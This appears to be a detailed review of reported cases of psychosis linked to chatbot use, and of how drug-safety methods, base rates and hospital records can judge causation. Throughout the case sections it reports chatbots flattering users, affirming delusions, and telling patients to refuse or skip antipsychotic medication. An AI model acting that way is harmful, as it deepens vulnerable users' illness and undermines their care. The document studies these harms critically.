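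Her delusions cleared with an antipsychotic, and she went home after seven days. Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the antidepressant and the stimulant, and she resumed using ChatGPT. Three months later, after sleeping little because of air travel, she again believed she was in contact with her brother, and she also thought ChatGPT was taking over her phone. She spent three days in hospital.

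Her illness came back after she resumed using the chatbot, but she was also taking the stimulant again, sleeping too little, and no longer taking the antipsychotic, so the relapse does not show that the chatbot was the cause. She was also using a newer model, GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". Pierre and colleagues found that her second set of delusions arose largely without the chatbot's encouragement, and they acknowledge that this makes a coincidence more plausible. The log of the first episode is evidence that the chatbot contributed, because it shows the chatbot supplying material for the belief as it formed. Akanksha Dadlani, a Stanford psychiatrist who was not involved, told Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* column that a retrospective report like this can establish only a correlation.

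*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes the youngest patient, a 13-year-old girl in London. Her parents brought her to an emergency department after seven days of cold symptoms, total insomnia, confusion and bizarre behaviour. She had a fast pulse and a slight fever, believed that others could hear her thoughts, and heard the voices of ancestors and politicians. When her parents took away her phone, they found thousands of messages to a chatbot, going back three months. The chatbot had told her that someone she liked returned her feelings. When she asked about past lives and ancestral practices, its answers suggested that she had supernatural powers.

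Doctors admitted her to a children's ward, where extensive tests found no physical disease. Her manic symptoms cleared over three weeks of intensive treatment at home with an antipsychotic and a short course of sedatives. About two months after she first came to hospital, she became depressed, and doctors diagnosed bipolar disorder.

That diagnosis weakens the case that the chatbot made her ill. She had relatives with mood disorders and had previously been anxious and depressed, with suicidal thoughts. Aquilina also mentions a probable viral infection and high-caffeine energy drinks. The chatbot may still have contributed by keeping her awake, since she later recalled staying up for five hours at night to talk to it. A provider could have seen the times of her messages, but not whether the late chats contributed to the mania or resulted from it, because sleeplessness might have been its first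 symptom.

### Advice against treatment

In two other cases the chatbot contradicted the patient's doctors. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s with no psychiatric history. At a recreational event he took about 10 grams of dried psilocybin mushrooms and a liquid psilocybin preparation, along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. He slept about five hours in total over the next six nights. He talked at length with ChatGPT and came to believe that his brain had been rewired and perfected. After about a week his partner and a friend took him to an emergency department.

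The man later gave the psychiatrists a transcript of the conversation, which had continued while he was in the emergency department. ChatGPT gave him some sensible advice, telling him to sleep, not to quit his job without a plan, and not to release an unedited two-hour recording of his thoughts. But most of its replies supported his beliefs, including one that read, "Your brain isn't fried. It's finally unboxed." When he asked why he was in hospital, it said that other people could mistake an inner awakening for mania or psychosis. It also discouraged him from taking olanzapine, the antipsychotic doctors had just prescribed.

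He refused the drug and gave the chatbot's advice as a reason. Doctors detained him under the Mental Health Act, and he agreed to take the drug once he was on the ward. His care plan included the instruction "no ChatGPT". Over two weeks, his sleep returned to normal and he became less grandiose. His care plan still restricted chatbots after he went home, but when he later entered a private hospital, staff at first found that he had hypomania, a milder form of mania. He stopped olanzapine there and recovered without it over the following weeks.

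Shah and Morrin consider the drugs the more likely cause of the patient's illness and call any contribution from the chatbot speculative. There is better evidence that the chatbot influenced his refusal of treatment, because the transcript contains the advice and he connected it with his decision. But he refused the same drug again in the private hospital, after he had cut back on chatbots, so he might have refused it the first time without encouragement.

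*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man whose doctors didn't know at first that a chatbot was involved. He had a history of social anxiety and came to a clinic for first episodes of psychosis. He believed that online media contained coded messages for him, and he avoided drinking water in case it dissolved the messages. His doctors prescribed the antipsychotic paliperidone, but after six weeks he had hardly improved. His parents noticed that he had become secretive and spent most evenings with a chatbot.

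A peer-support worker, whose job is to build trust with patients, got the patient to talk about the chatbot, which he called Noah and considered the only one who understood him. When he worried about his tablets, Noah agreed that "all chemicals are poisons" and encouraged him to skip doses. He had not been taking the drug reliably when it seemed to fail. With his agreement, the doctors switched him to long-acting injections so that he no longer had to decide each day whether to take a tablet. They also explained how chatbots work and helped him rely mainly on a support group that met in person. Over about three months his delusions weakened, and he complained that Noah had misled him.

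A provider's log could have shown the advice to skip doses, but not whether the patient followed it or that his doctors thought the drug was not working. The doctors did not know about the advice until the peer-support worker spoke to him. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas do not mention reading the chats, so Noah's words may come from the patient's memory. They also note that he may have skipped doses for other reasons, such as not believing he was ill.

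### The six cases compared

The last column lists facts that the provider could have learned only if the user typed them.

| Case | Other possible causes | Did the authors see the chat? | Course after use stopped or fell | Outside the provider's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man, 60 (Eichenberger and colleagues) | Own reading about salt | No | Chatbot use not reported; recovered without bromide | Buying and eating bromide |
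| Man, 63 (Saenger and colleagues) | Doctor's earlier reassurance | Yes | Chatbot use not reported; symptoms cleared in hospital | Day spent at home; diagnosis |
| Woman, 26 (Pierre and colleagues) | Sleep loss, stimulant, mood disorder | Yes | Recovered on medication; relapsed after resuming use | Changes of medication; two admissions |
| Man, 30s (Shah and Morrin) | Several drugs, sleep loss, stress | Yes, one conversation | Improved on medication; later hypomanic despite restrictions | Refusal of olanzapine; recovery |
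| Man, 19 (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas) | Existing psychosis, lack of insight | Not mentioned | Improved over three months on injections | Missed doses; apparent treatment failure |
| Girl, 13 (Aquilina) | Family history, infection, caffeine | Parents found it; content described | Mania cleared on medication; depression followed | Fever; later bipolar diagnosis |

Reduced chatbot use was not the only change in any of the four psychiatric cases. The patients also received medication, slept more or stopped taking drugs, so an improvement after chatbot use stopped is weak evidence that the chatbot contributed to the illness. Doctors could hardly withhold treatment from a psychotic patient to test whether stopping chatbot use was enough.

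### What AI-associated psychosis means

Many clinicians call cases like these AI-associated psychosis, meaning psychotic symptoms that begin or worsen alongside chatbot use. The term is not a diagnosis. The woman left hospital with a diagnosis of unspecified psychosis, the man in his 30s had a substance-induced manic episode, and the girl had bipolar disorder.

The word "associated" leaves open what caused what. Karthik Sarma, one of the woman's doctors, describes three possibilities in *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* (López González). Heavy chatbot use may be a symptom of the illness, just as one of Sarma's patients takes many showers when becoming manic. It may cause psychosis in someone who would otherwise have stayed well. Or it may make an illness that was coming anyway start earlier or become more severe. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*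 (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) adds that the influence can run both ways: early symptoms lead to more chatbot use, which then makes the symptoms worse.

Most psychiatrists who use the term "AI psychosis" are careful with it. Hudon and Stip (2025), in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”*, say explicitly that they are not proposing a new syndrome. Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026), in *Characterizing the spiral*, prefer "AI-associated delusions". Olisaeloka and colleagues note that delusions are far more common in published accounts than hallucinations or disordered thinking, so the narrower name suits most of them. It fits the 13-year-old less well because she also heard voices.

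Sceptics doubt that "AI psychosis" is a new phenomenon. People with psychosis have long built radio, television and the internet into their delusions, and *AI psychosis is not a new threat* places chatbots in that tradition. One published case fits this view well. *Machine Madness* (Caldwell and Ho, 2025) describes a 41-year-old man with earlier substance-induced psychosis who called the police because he felt that unseen forces were targeting him for his work with AI. Tests pointed to cannabis and anabolic steroids. His delusions were about AI, but the report contains no conversation in which a chatbot encouraged them.

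That explanation is less convincing for the woman at UCSF and the man in his 30s. ChatGPT answered both of them and added details to their beliefs, which a television cannot do for a viewer who thinks it is sending messages. Augustin and colleagues propose that a chatbot can amplify a delusion by copying the user's language, producing personalized content and agreeing with the user's claims without checking them against reality. They present this as a research framework that still has to be tested.

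A loose label also groups different harms together. The man who ate bromide became psychotic after consulting a chatbot, and some reviews include him with the other cases, but bromide poisoning caused his psychosis. Better product warnings might have prevented his illness even if ChatGPT had stayed just as agreeable.

There is less clinical evidence than the number of publications suggests. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, from August 2026, found seven articles on AI psychosis, of which six were conceptual and one tested chatbots on written scenarios. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026) refers to 35 cases, but these are publications, including reviews, opinion articles and studies of apps that seemed to help. It labels only four simply as case reports, and all four patients are described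 above. It also lists a series of three autistic patients aged 14 to 30 who had used chatbots intensively. Between them, they had mania with repeated admissions and severe depression with self-harm, and one died by suicide.

### How cases get lost

Doctors can report only on patients who come to them. The man with double vision called an ambulance because he had a third episode. Without that episode, he might have stayed at home, and his conversation with ChatGPT would have looked harmless to everyone, including him.

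Staff then have to find out that the patient used a chatbot, and Abesadze and colleagues point out that clinicians do not routinely ask about AI use. In the cases above, they found out because a peer-support worker gained a patient's trust, parents confiscated a phone, or a man recovered enough to explain what he had been eating. A psychotic patient may also keep the conversations secret or see nothing unusual in them.

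Some patients leave before doctors can finish examining other causes. The man who feared unseen forces declined admission and left the emergency department the next day. Caldwell and Ho could not establish whether he had been hearing things, and they do not describe what happened to him afterward.

Patients may also refuse consent, and doctors may never write the case up. By January 2026 Joseph Pierre of UCSF had seen a handful of cases, but his team had published a detailed report on only one. Reports of new kinds of cases are easier to publish. Pierre and colleagues, Caldwell and Ho, Shah and Morrin and Aquilina each present their case as the first, or among the first, of its kind. Once such cases are familiar, doctors and editors will have less reason to publish the next one, so reports could become less frequent even as the number of patients rises.

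Suppose, as a hypothetical, that 1,000 people become psychotic partly because of a chatbot. Of these, 400 see a psychiatrist, chatbot use comes up in 100 of those cases, 50 of those patients consent to a case report, and doctors publish 2. If every psychiatrist asked about chatbots, the subject would come up in all 400 cases, and at the same rates of consent and publication, doctors would publish 8 reports, four times as many for the same amount of harm.

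Publication can delay a case report by months. Caldwell and Ho submitted their short report on 15 August 2025, and the journal accepted it on 25 September and published it on 30 December, four and a half months after submission. Treatment and follow-up add time before submission, and the 19-year-old's doctors had followed him for about three months after changing his medication. Some articles move faster. The journal that published the UCSF case released Pierre and colleagues' article ahead of its issue because the topic was timely, and Østergaard's July 2025 editorial, which did not depend on a patient's case, went from submission to acceptance in two days. The chatbot a patient uses can also change before the report appears, as it did for the woman treated at UCSF, who had moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5 before doctors elsewhere could read about her.

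### Warning signs and questions for clinicians

Pierre and colleagues suggest two warning signs for doctors: immersion, when a person talks to a chatbot at the expense of human company, and deification, when the person treats it as a superhuman intelligence. They based immersion on their own patient and on press accounts. They inferred deification from research on why people trust language models and on people who see AI as magical, and they say only that it might be a risk factor. Many people who use chatbots heavily never become psychotic, so immersion alone cannot predict who will fall ill. Another possible sign, sleep loss, appears in at least three of the psychiatric cases, but it is also a common symptom and trigger of mania.

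The 19-year-old's case suggests that when an antipsychotic seems not to work in a patient who spends much of the day online, the doctor can ask whether a chatbot has influenced how the patient takes it. Otherwise the doctor might raise the dose of, or replace, a drug that the patient has hardly taken.

Several of the authors recommend questions to ask. Put in plain words, they include:

- Which chatbots do you use, how many hours a day, and for what?
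- Do you keep the conversations secret, or rely on them for emotional support?
- How far do you trust the answers, and does the chatbot seem like a person to you?
- Do you use it more when you can't sleep, are under stress or have taken drugs?
- Has your use affected your work or your relationships?

The questions about trust and timing come from Olisaeloka and colleagues. The others come from Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, and from Shah and Morrin. Eichenberger and colleagues advise doctors to consider where patients with physical symptoms get their health information. In the Swiss case, knowing exactly how the patient phrased his question would also have helped.

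Clinicians can ask about chatbot use more easily than they can decide how to respond to it. The 19-year-old's team told him that Noah's advice had put his health at risk, and avoided arguing about whether the advice was right. Staff on the ward that banned ChatGPT had to weigh the man's right to receive information against his treatment. Shah and Morrin considered the ban proportionate because he lacked the capacity to decide about chatbot use at the time and staff kept it temporary and under review. Neither report can show that these measures worked, because both patients received other treatment at the same time.

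Measures that protect a patient can also destroy evidence. The 19-year-old's safety plan included deleting his chat history and turning off the chatbot's memory. That may have made it easier for him to leave Noah behind, but it also removed the record that could have shown how often the chatbot told him to skip his tablets and whether he had already decided to skip them. If the patient agrees, a doctor could save a copy of the chats before they are deleted.

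## When do individual cases amount to a warning signal?

Drug regulators have long had to decide what a few worrying cases mean. When a patient falls ill after starting a new medicine, the doctor seldom knows whether the medicine caused the illness, so national centres collect and compare reports of suspected harm. They look for a safety signal, a pattern in the reports that justifies investigation but does not establish whether the medicine caused the harm or how often the harm occurs. Assessors first judge each report on its own, then analysts check whether there are more reports than coincidence would produce.

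### How assessors judge a single report

An assessor asks whether the symptoms began a believable time after the patient took the drug, improved when the patient stopped, returned on restarting, and got worse at a higher dose. The assessor also considers whether an illness or another drug could explain the symptoms, and whether there is a plausible way for the drug to cause them.

The WHO-UMC system, which the World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden developed with national centres, uses most of these answers to assign each case to a category. These are the four main categories.

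| Category | Timing | Other causes | After stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | Plausible | Cannot explain the event | Improvement that itself points to the drug |
| Probable | Reasonable | Unlikely to explain it | Clinically reasonable improvement |
| Possible | Reasonable | Could also explain it | Unclear or unknown |
| Unlikely | Improbable | Offer a plausible explanation | Not specified |

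Two further categories cover reports that still need more data and reports that nobody can complete or verify. For a "certain" rating, the event must also be a specific disorder or a recognised drug effect, and it must return when the patient restarts the drug, unless the evidence is already convincing. Most reports are rated "possible" or "probable". The system reduces disagreement between assessors, but it cannot prove that the drug caused the event or measure how likely that is.

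The Naranjo scale, a common alternative, scores the answers to ten questions. A total of 1 to 4 means "possible", 5 to 8 "probable" and 9 or more "definite". In *Herpetic anterior uveitis following COVID-19 vaccines*, every patient with this eye inflammation scored 2. Each got two points because the inflammation followed the vaccine and one for objective evidence, but lost one because other causes could explain it. The two points for timing would have been enough for "possible" on their own. Many of the other questions go unanswered in practice. When Murali, Suppes and colleagues (2021) reviewed 1,676 reactions at a children's hospital in *Utilization of the Naranjo scale to evaluate adverse drug reactions*, the answer to four of the ten questions was "unknown" more than 85% of the time.

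### Rating two chatbot cases

The bromide case involves two causal claims that deserve different ratings. The claim that bromide made the man ill is close to "certain". He had eaten it for three months, tests for alcohol and other drugs were normal, and he recovered after he stopped. Bromide poisoning is also a specific disorder with its own blood test, so the diagnosis did not depend on seeing whether the illness returned if he took bromide again. A strict assessor might still choose "probable" for the psychosis, because the doctors also found a vitamin B12 deficiency, which can cause psychosis when severe.

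The claim that ChatGPT led the man in *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* to eat bromide is rated only "possible". He consulted ChatGPT before his three months of eating bromide, but he was already determined to give up chloride and could have read about bromide elsewhere. According to the paper, he may have used either version 3.5 or version 4.0. A copy of the chat could raise or lower the rating.

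The 26-year-old woman treated at UCSF also rates as "possible". Her delusions grew during a night of chatting, so the timing fits a chatbot effect. But lost sleep, a stimulant and what Pierre and colleagues call a propensity for magical thinking could also explain them. Her recovery and relapse are weak evidence about the chatbot's role because her medication changed each time. Even a relapse without a medication change could not have raised the rating to "certain", since delusions have many causes besides chatbots.

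On the Naranjo scale, a generous assessor would score her case 4, with two points for timing, one for improvement and two for relapse, minus one for other causes. An assessor who gave no points for improvement or relapse would score it 1, and both scores fall in the "possible" category.

The rating also depends on which outcome the assessor chooses. Shah and Morrin thought drugs were the more likely cause of their patient's mania, so a chatbot's part in the onset would rate as "unlikely". He cited the chatbot's advice in refusing olanzapine, but he later refused the same drug after cutting back on chatbots, so its part in the refusal would rate as "possible".

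### Where a chatbot differs from a drug

A report that names only "ChatGPT" leaves the exposure largely undefined, because a chatbot can change overnight, unlike a blood thinner tablet, which contains the same substance in every packet. In August 2026, OpenAI made a new model, GPT-5.6 Luna, the default for ChatGPT's free users and at the same time lifted their limits on text messages, according to Asianet Newsable's *ChatGPT Tops 1B Weekly Users As OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.6*.

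Dose is even harder to define. An hour spent discussing recipes with a chatbot is hardly the same exposure as an hour spent discussing a dead brother's digital traces. The user also helps to produce the content. The woman at UCSF, for example, told ChatGPT to use "magical realism energy" while she pressed it for information about her brother, and some of what it then told her responded to beliefs she already had.

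Illness can also increase chatbot use, because heavy use may be a symptom or a search for help. Surveys cited in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found that 24% to 48.7% of users had used language models for their mental health. If the sickest people use chatbots the most, heavy use will correlate with severe symptoms even if the chatbot has no effect. Drug researchers have the same problem when patients take a medicine for the first symptoms of an undiagnosed disease, and the medicine then appears to have caused the disease.

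Researchers can investigate whether harm is plausible more easily with chatbots than with many drugs, because they can send the same message to a model repeatedly without endangering anyone. Psychiatric News' *ChatGPT unwittingly reinforces users’ psychotic ideations* describes a test by Elaine Shen and colleagues, published in March 2026, in which every version of ChatGPT they tried gave some inappropriate or only partly appropriate replies to psychotic prompts. *Technological folie à deux* proposes that a user and a chatbot can strengthen each other's statements of a belief over a long conversation, but presents this as a theoretical risk. The replies in the test make harm plausible, but tests with artificial prompts cannot show whether such replies make people ill.

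### How many cases would occur by coincidence

Many ChatGPT users will become psychotic in any year for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT. *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17* (Jongsma, Turner and colleagues, 2019) combined studies of first episodes and estimated 26.6 new cases per 100,000 people per year (95% confidence interval 22.0 to 31.7). ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in late February 2026, according to CTV News' *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*. At that rate, about 240,000 of them would develop a psychotic disorder each year even if chatbots had no effect. This estimate changes considerably with the assumptions.

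| Rate per 100,000 person-years | Weekly users | Expected first episodes a year |
|---|---|---|
| 27 (pooled estimate, rounded) | 900 million | 243,000 |
| 22.0 (lower end of the interval) | 900 million | 198,000 |
| 31.7 (upper end of the interval) | 900 million | 285,000 |
| 6 (Santiago, Spain) | 900 million | 54,000 |
| 46.1 (Paris) | 900 million | 415,000 |
| 27 | 1.2 billion | 324,000 |

The rates for Santiago and Paris come from a study of several places, reported by Healio (2017). The figure of 1.2 billion users is for November 2026 and comes from Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI*.

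The calculation assumes that all users are aged 18 to 64, the range that Jongsma and colleagues covered. Men aged 18 to 24 had the highest rates in the study that Healio reported, so a young user base would raise the expected number, while children and pensioners would probably lower it. The calculation also applies one rate to the whole world, although 79% of the studies behind it came from Europe and only 6% from Asia. Studies based on population registers also tended to find higher rates than those that counted people arriving at a clinic. The calculation further assumes that the same people use ChatGPT all year, that none of them has been psychotic before, and that their risk is otherwise average.

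Even the lowest figure in the table is far above the number of published cases. The largest study of press reports includes 36 cases, and a hundred times that number would still be 1.5% of 243,000. The number of known cases is therefore no evidence that chatbot users fall ill unusually often.

It is not evidence of safety either. If ChatGPT raised the incidence of psychosis among its users by 1%, about 2,400 more people would become psychotic each year. A worldwide count would not reveal these extra cases, because the uncertainty in the pooled rate alone is more than 40,000 cases in either direction.

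Widespread use also makes timing a weak criterion. By definition, a weekly user who becomes psychotic has used ChatGPT within about a week of falling ill. If only one person in 10,000 took a drug, psychosis within days of the first tablet would be much more striking. For chatbots, a sudden increase in use before the first symptom would be more informative than the date of the last chat, provided the increase was not itself a symptom.

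### Why bromide poisoning needs fewer cases

Bromide was once an ingredient of common sedatives. *Unexplained Bromide Toxicity Presenting as Hyperchloremia and a Negative Anion Gap* reports that up to 8% of psychiatric patients admitted in the early 20th century had raised bromide levels, so one more case would have been unremarkable then. Poisoning is rare now that the sedatives have largely disappeared, and its unusual laboratory results make it hard to confuse with other conditions once a doctor considers it.

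Suppose that, worldwide, 0.1 cases a year would by coincidence involve someone who had recently asked a chatbot what could replace salt. Three or more such cases would then occur by chance in the same year about once in 6,500 years, so three reports in a year would be a strong signal. But three extra cases of psychosis among 243,000 would be undetectable, because random variation could easily change that total by 1,000.

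A signal also needs less support when it is easy to check. Eichenberger and colleagues could test ChatGPT themselves, so they did not need to wait for a second patient before warning other doctors. To investigate whether chatbots cause psychosis, researchers would have to follow large groups of people, which is harder to justify based on one report.

### Missing reports, repeated reports and the news

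Because most cases go unreported, reports can multiply without any increase in harm, as they would if every psychiatrist began asking patients about chatbots. News coverage can also prompt doctors and relatives to report cases they otherwise wouldn't have, and reports can fall again when the coverage ends.

In *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026) examined how the press covers such cases. They searched Google News in English and French, screened the first 100 results of each search, and kept 71 articles about 36 cases. Two people coded each article independently. The researchers did not check the events against medical or court records, because they were studying the coverage itself.

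Most of the study's percentages count articles rather than cases. The abstract gives suicide as the outcome in 35 of 61 "cases", but the study contains only 36 cases. The 61 are articles with enough information to code, so a death that seven outlets covered would count seven times. For the same reason, the study cannot show that chatbots are more dangerous for children, although 19 of 21 reports about minors described a death, compared with 17 of 35 about adults. That difference may partly reflect lawsuits by bereaved parents, since 42 of the 45 articles with information on legal action mentioned a lawsuit.

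The articles also lack much of the information an assessor would need. Only 4 of the 71 noted other possible explanations, and 38 did not make clear whether the person had a history of mental illness. The main evidence was chat logs or screenshots in 34 of the 61 coded articles, and police or medical documents in one.

Chung and colleagues see a "credible risk" because the stories consistently describe users spiraling into crisis after a chatbot seems to understand them or encourages them. This consistency would be stronger evidence if the stories came from independent observers. But journalists read one another's work, and many of these articles drew on court complaints, in which lawyers have reason to emphasize the chatbot's role.

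Incident databases can inherit these problems. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that gathers news stories and uses AI to summarise and classify them. One entry, *AI Chatbots Linked to Wave of Psychosis and Mental Health Crises* (2025), relies largely on press reports about the UCSF psychiatrist Keith Sakata, who had seen 12 patients in hospital. Pierre and colleagues work at the same university, so the patient in their case report could be one of the 12. Anyone adding her to those 12 might count her twice.

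Other entries describe different kinds of evidence as incidents. OECD's *Stanford Study Finds AI Therapy Chatbots Give Dangerous and Stigmatizing Mental Health* (2025) concerns a test of chatbots' replies, not a particular patient. OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* covers a Danish study of patient records. Its AI-generated explanation states that chatbot use "directly led" to worse health, but a search of clinical notes cannot establish that. OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Psychosis, Suicides, and Mental Health Crises* (2025) includes an article about a job vacancy at OpenAI. Researchers can use such entries to find cases, but counting them would mix patients, experiments and commentary.

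The AI Incident Database, a separate project, groups reports of the same event to reduce duplication. It lists the bromide poisoning, which involved one patient, as one incident with five reports. The database still depends on somebody publishing or submitting each case.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, and it began withdrawing it three days later. The earliest press account of delusions involving chatbots that Pierre and colleagues cite appeared in Rolling Stone on 4 May. The New York Times, Futurism and the Wall Street Journal published others between June and August.

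The sequence is consistent with the update having a real effect, since a model that agrees more readily could strengthen more delusions, and OpenAI changed the model for a great many people at once. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, 24 of the 28 patients whose records suggested AI psychosis had interactions documented after GPT-4o's release. But that release was in May 2024, almost a year before the update, so the figure is not evidence about the update in particular.

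Some cases don't fit the dates of the update. Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues describe a 29-year-old mother who asked ChatGPT for marriage advice in March 2025 and came to believe that it was putting her in touch with "guardians" from another plane of reality. Her use began before the update but may have continued through it. The woman at UCSF probably fell ill after OpenAI withdrew the update. She relapsed while using GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Her first admission was about three months before the relapse, so it was in May or later. A version available for a few days cannot account for every case, though both women could still have been affected by sycophancy in other versions of GPT-4o.

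Growth in use explains a rise in cases equally well. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in March 2025 and 700 million in August, more than four times as many as a year earlier, according to Newsio's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to hit 700 million weekly users* (2025). At 27 first episodes per 100,000 people a year, the number expected among users by coincidence would have risen from 135,000 a year in March to 189,000 a year in August. The August figure would have been more than four times that of a year earlier.

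Two other changes came at about the same time. In April 2025 ChatGPT began to draw on paying users' earlier conversations, which could have let a delusion carry over from one chat to the next. Once newspapers had described the first cases, relatives and doctors also knew what to look for, and reporters looked for more. Pierre and colleagues themselves raise the possibility that the coverage is partly a moral panic. Another reason for caution is that the sharp rise in risky conversations that Sharma and colleagues found around June 2025 was in conversations with Claude, another company's product.

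Article dates are not enough to distinguish between these explanations. Chung and colleagues searched for articles from November 2022 onward, but every article they included appeared between September 2025 and January 2026, after the stories that Pierre and colleagues cite. Seven lawsuits were filed against OpenAI during that period, in November 2025. A chart of the articles by date would therefore peak months after the update, regardless of when the patients fell ill.

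A better test would use the dates when symptoms began, divide the cases by the number of active users, and compare ChatGPT with chatbots that had no such update. If cases per user rose in late April and fell after the withdrawal, but only on ChatGPT, growth in use would not explain the pattern. Comparing users with and without the new memory feature would help separate its effect. The update's short duration makes this test difficult, because among 500 million users about 1,500 first episodes would begin by coincidence in any four days. Also, nobody systematically records the dates of these episodes and the patients' chatbot use.

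### Reporting schemes for chatbots

By late 2026 no regulator or professional body appears to have opened a working system for reporting adverse events from general-purpose chatbots, so there is no official total of reports. Frances and Ramos wrote in Psychiatric Times' *Preliminary Report on Dangers of AI Chatbots* (2025) that they knew of no systematic monitoring. They searched academic databases and the news, and their examples mix harm to real users with the results of stress tests. In August 2026 *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* still called for a public register where health professionals, users and relatives could report harms, as they can for drugs. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, published in May, reported that a committee advising the US Food and Drug Administration was considering how to oversee AI tools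 for mental health.

Some clinicians have given journalists accounts that they might otherwise have given to a register. *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) reports that more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists described their experiences, mostly negative, to the New York Times. Such accounts can show which problems clinicians encounter, but not how many patients they involve or how many clinicians had nothing to report.

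A register would also need a name for what it collects. *Digital Adverse Events* argues that "AI-induced psychosis" is too narrow and implies a cause that the evidence does not support. A broader category could cover the man with double vision who delayed going to hospital, as well as patients with delusions.

To be useful to an assessor, a report would have to include the dates when chatbot use began, when it increased and when symptoms appeared. It would also have to include the model, if known, and any drugs or loss of sleep. It should record what else changed when the patient stopped using the chatbot. A saved copy of the chat would help, with the patient's permission, and a case number would let staff recognise when a doctor, a relative and a newspaper had all reported the same patient.

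With enough reports, analysts could use a method from drug safety that doesn't require knowing how many people use each product. They would compare the share of one product's reports that involve a given harm with the share for all other products. Suppose 200 of 2,000 reports about one chatbot concern delusions, compared with 400 of 8,000 about its competitors. The first chatbot's share is 10%, twice its competitors' 5%, which would justify a closer look. But the ratio can rise without any new cases. If a newspaper story prompted another 200 people to report old cases of delusions linked to that chatbot, its share would rise to 18% and the ratio from 2 to 3.6.

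## What do hospital and psychiatric records show about frequency?

Hospitals already hold something close to the register that chatbots lack. Psychiatric staff sometimes mention chatbots in their notes on patients, and researchers can search those notes without waiting for a doctor to write up a case. In two studies published in 2026, one Danish and one American, researchers did this without each patient's consent, because a regional legal office and a hospital ethics board had waived that requirement. They knew how many patients' notes they had searched, so they could report a share of patients as well as a number of cases.

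### How a search of notes works

Researchers first choose the patients and the period, and then the words to search for. A search for "ChatGPT" alone misses notes that spell it "Chat GTP", so the list has to include likely misspellings. A search for "AI" finds more notes, but in some of them the letters stand for aortic insufficiency, a leaking heart valve. A program pulls out every note with a match, and people then read them to separate patients who think a chatbot is sending them secret messages from those who used one to write a job application.

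The readers sort the notes by criteria agreed in advance. If a note records that ChatGPT confirmed a patient's belief that his neighbours were watching him, one reader may conclude that the chatbot made a delusion worse. Another may object that the patient was just as convinced before he asked, or that he misread the reply. So at least two people usually read each note independently, then discuss their disagreements or let a third person decide.

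A short clinical note can also be accurate but misleading. *The Parallel Consultation* (Kahlon, Wallace and colleagues, 2026), a review of how patients' chatbot use affects psychiatric care, describes a 33-year-old man with schizophrenia who had been stable on an antipsychotic. He asked ChatGPT for routine advice about safety at home and gradually began to read its generic answers as warnings meant for him. He stopped his medication and relapsed. If his doctor had written only that he stopped treatment after warnings from ChatGPT, a reader would have thought that ChatGPT had given him personal warnings rather than generic safety advice.

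### 38 patients in Denmark

Østergaard and two colleagues searched the records of the psychiatric services of the Central Denmark Region, which has about 1.4 million inhabitants, and published the results in *Acta Psychiatrica Scandinavica* in 2026. The search covered 53,974 patients who had at least one contact with the services between September 2022 and June 2025. The researchers looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and ten likely misspellings of each, which they generated with ChatGPT.

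Of 10.7 million notes, 181 (about one in 59,000) contained one of the terms, and these concerned 126 patients. Two of the researchers read the notes independently and agreed that those of 38 patients were compatible with harmful use. They defined harmful use broadly, including cases where a chatbot reinforced a delusion or was merely its subject, and cases where patients used one for compulsive checking, to count calories during an eating disorder, or to ask about suicide methods.

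Delusions were the main problem in 11 of the 38 patients, suicidality or self-harm in 6, and eating disorders in 5. The other 16 fell into seven categories, including mania, depression and anxiety, with fewer than five patients in each. Privacy rules prevented the researchers from giving exact numbers for the small categories or describing any patient's symptoms in detail, so readers cannot assess individual cases as they could with a case report.

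The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, for example to understand a diagnosis, talk through problems or feel less lonely. Another 20 used them for practical tasks. Staff may be more likely to record harmful use than constructive use, or the reverse, so these numbers do not show that chatbots help almost as many patients as they harm. "Constructive" also describes the purpose of the use rather than its result. The category included patients who typed in their symptoms and asked for an interpretation, which is roughly what the Swiss man with double vision did before he stayed at home for a day.

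In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard argued that enough is now known to call chatbots risky for people with severe mental illness such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. He acknowledged that the study does not prove a causal link, so the 38 cases alone give only limited support to his warning.

### 28 patients at Vanderbilt

The American study comes from Vanderbilt University Medical Center. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, published in *JAMA Psychiatry* in October 2026, covers notes on 215,712 patients in mental health care from December 2022 to mid-April 2026. The search terms were broader than those used in Denmark and, according to the earlier preprint, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, included "AI". But the researchers kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic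 disorder, so they would not have counted an eating disorder or a suicide attempt without psychosis.

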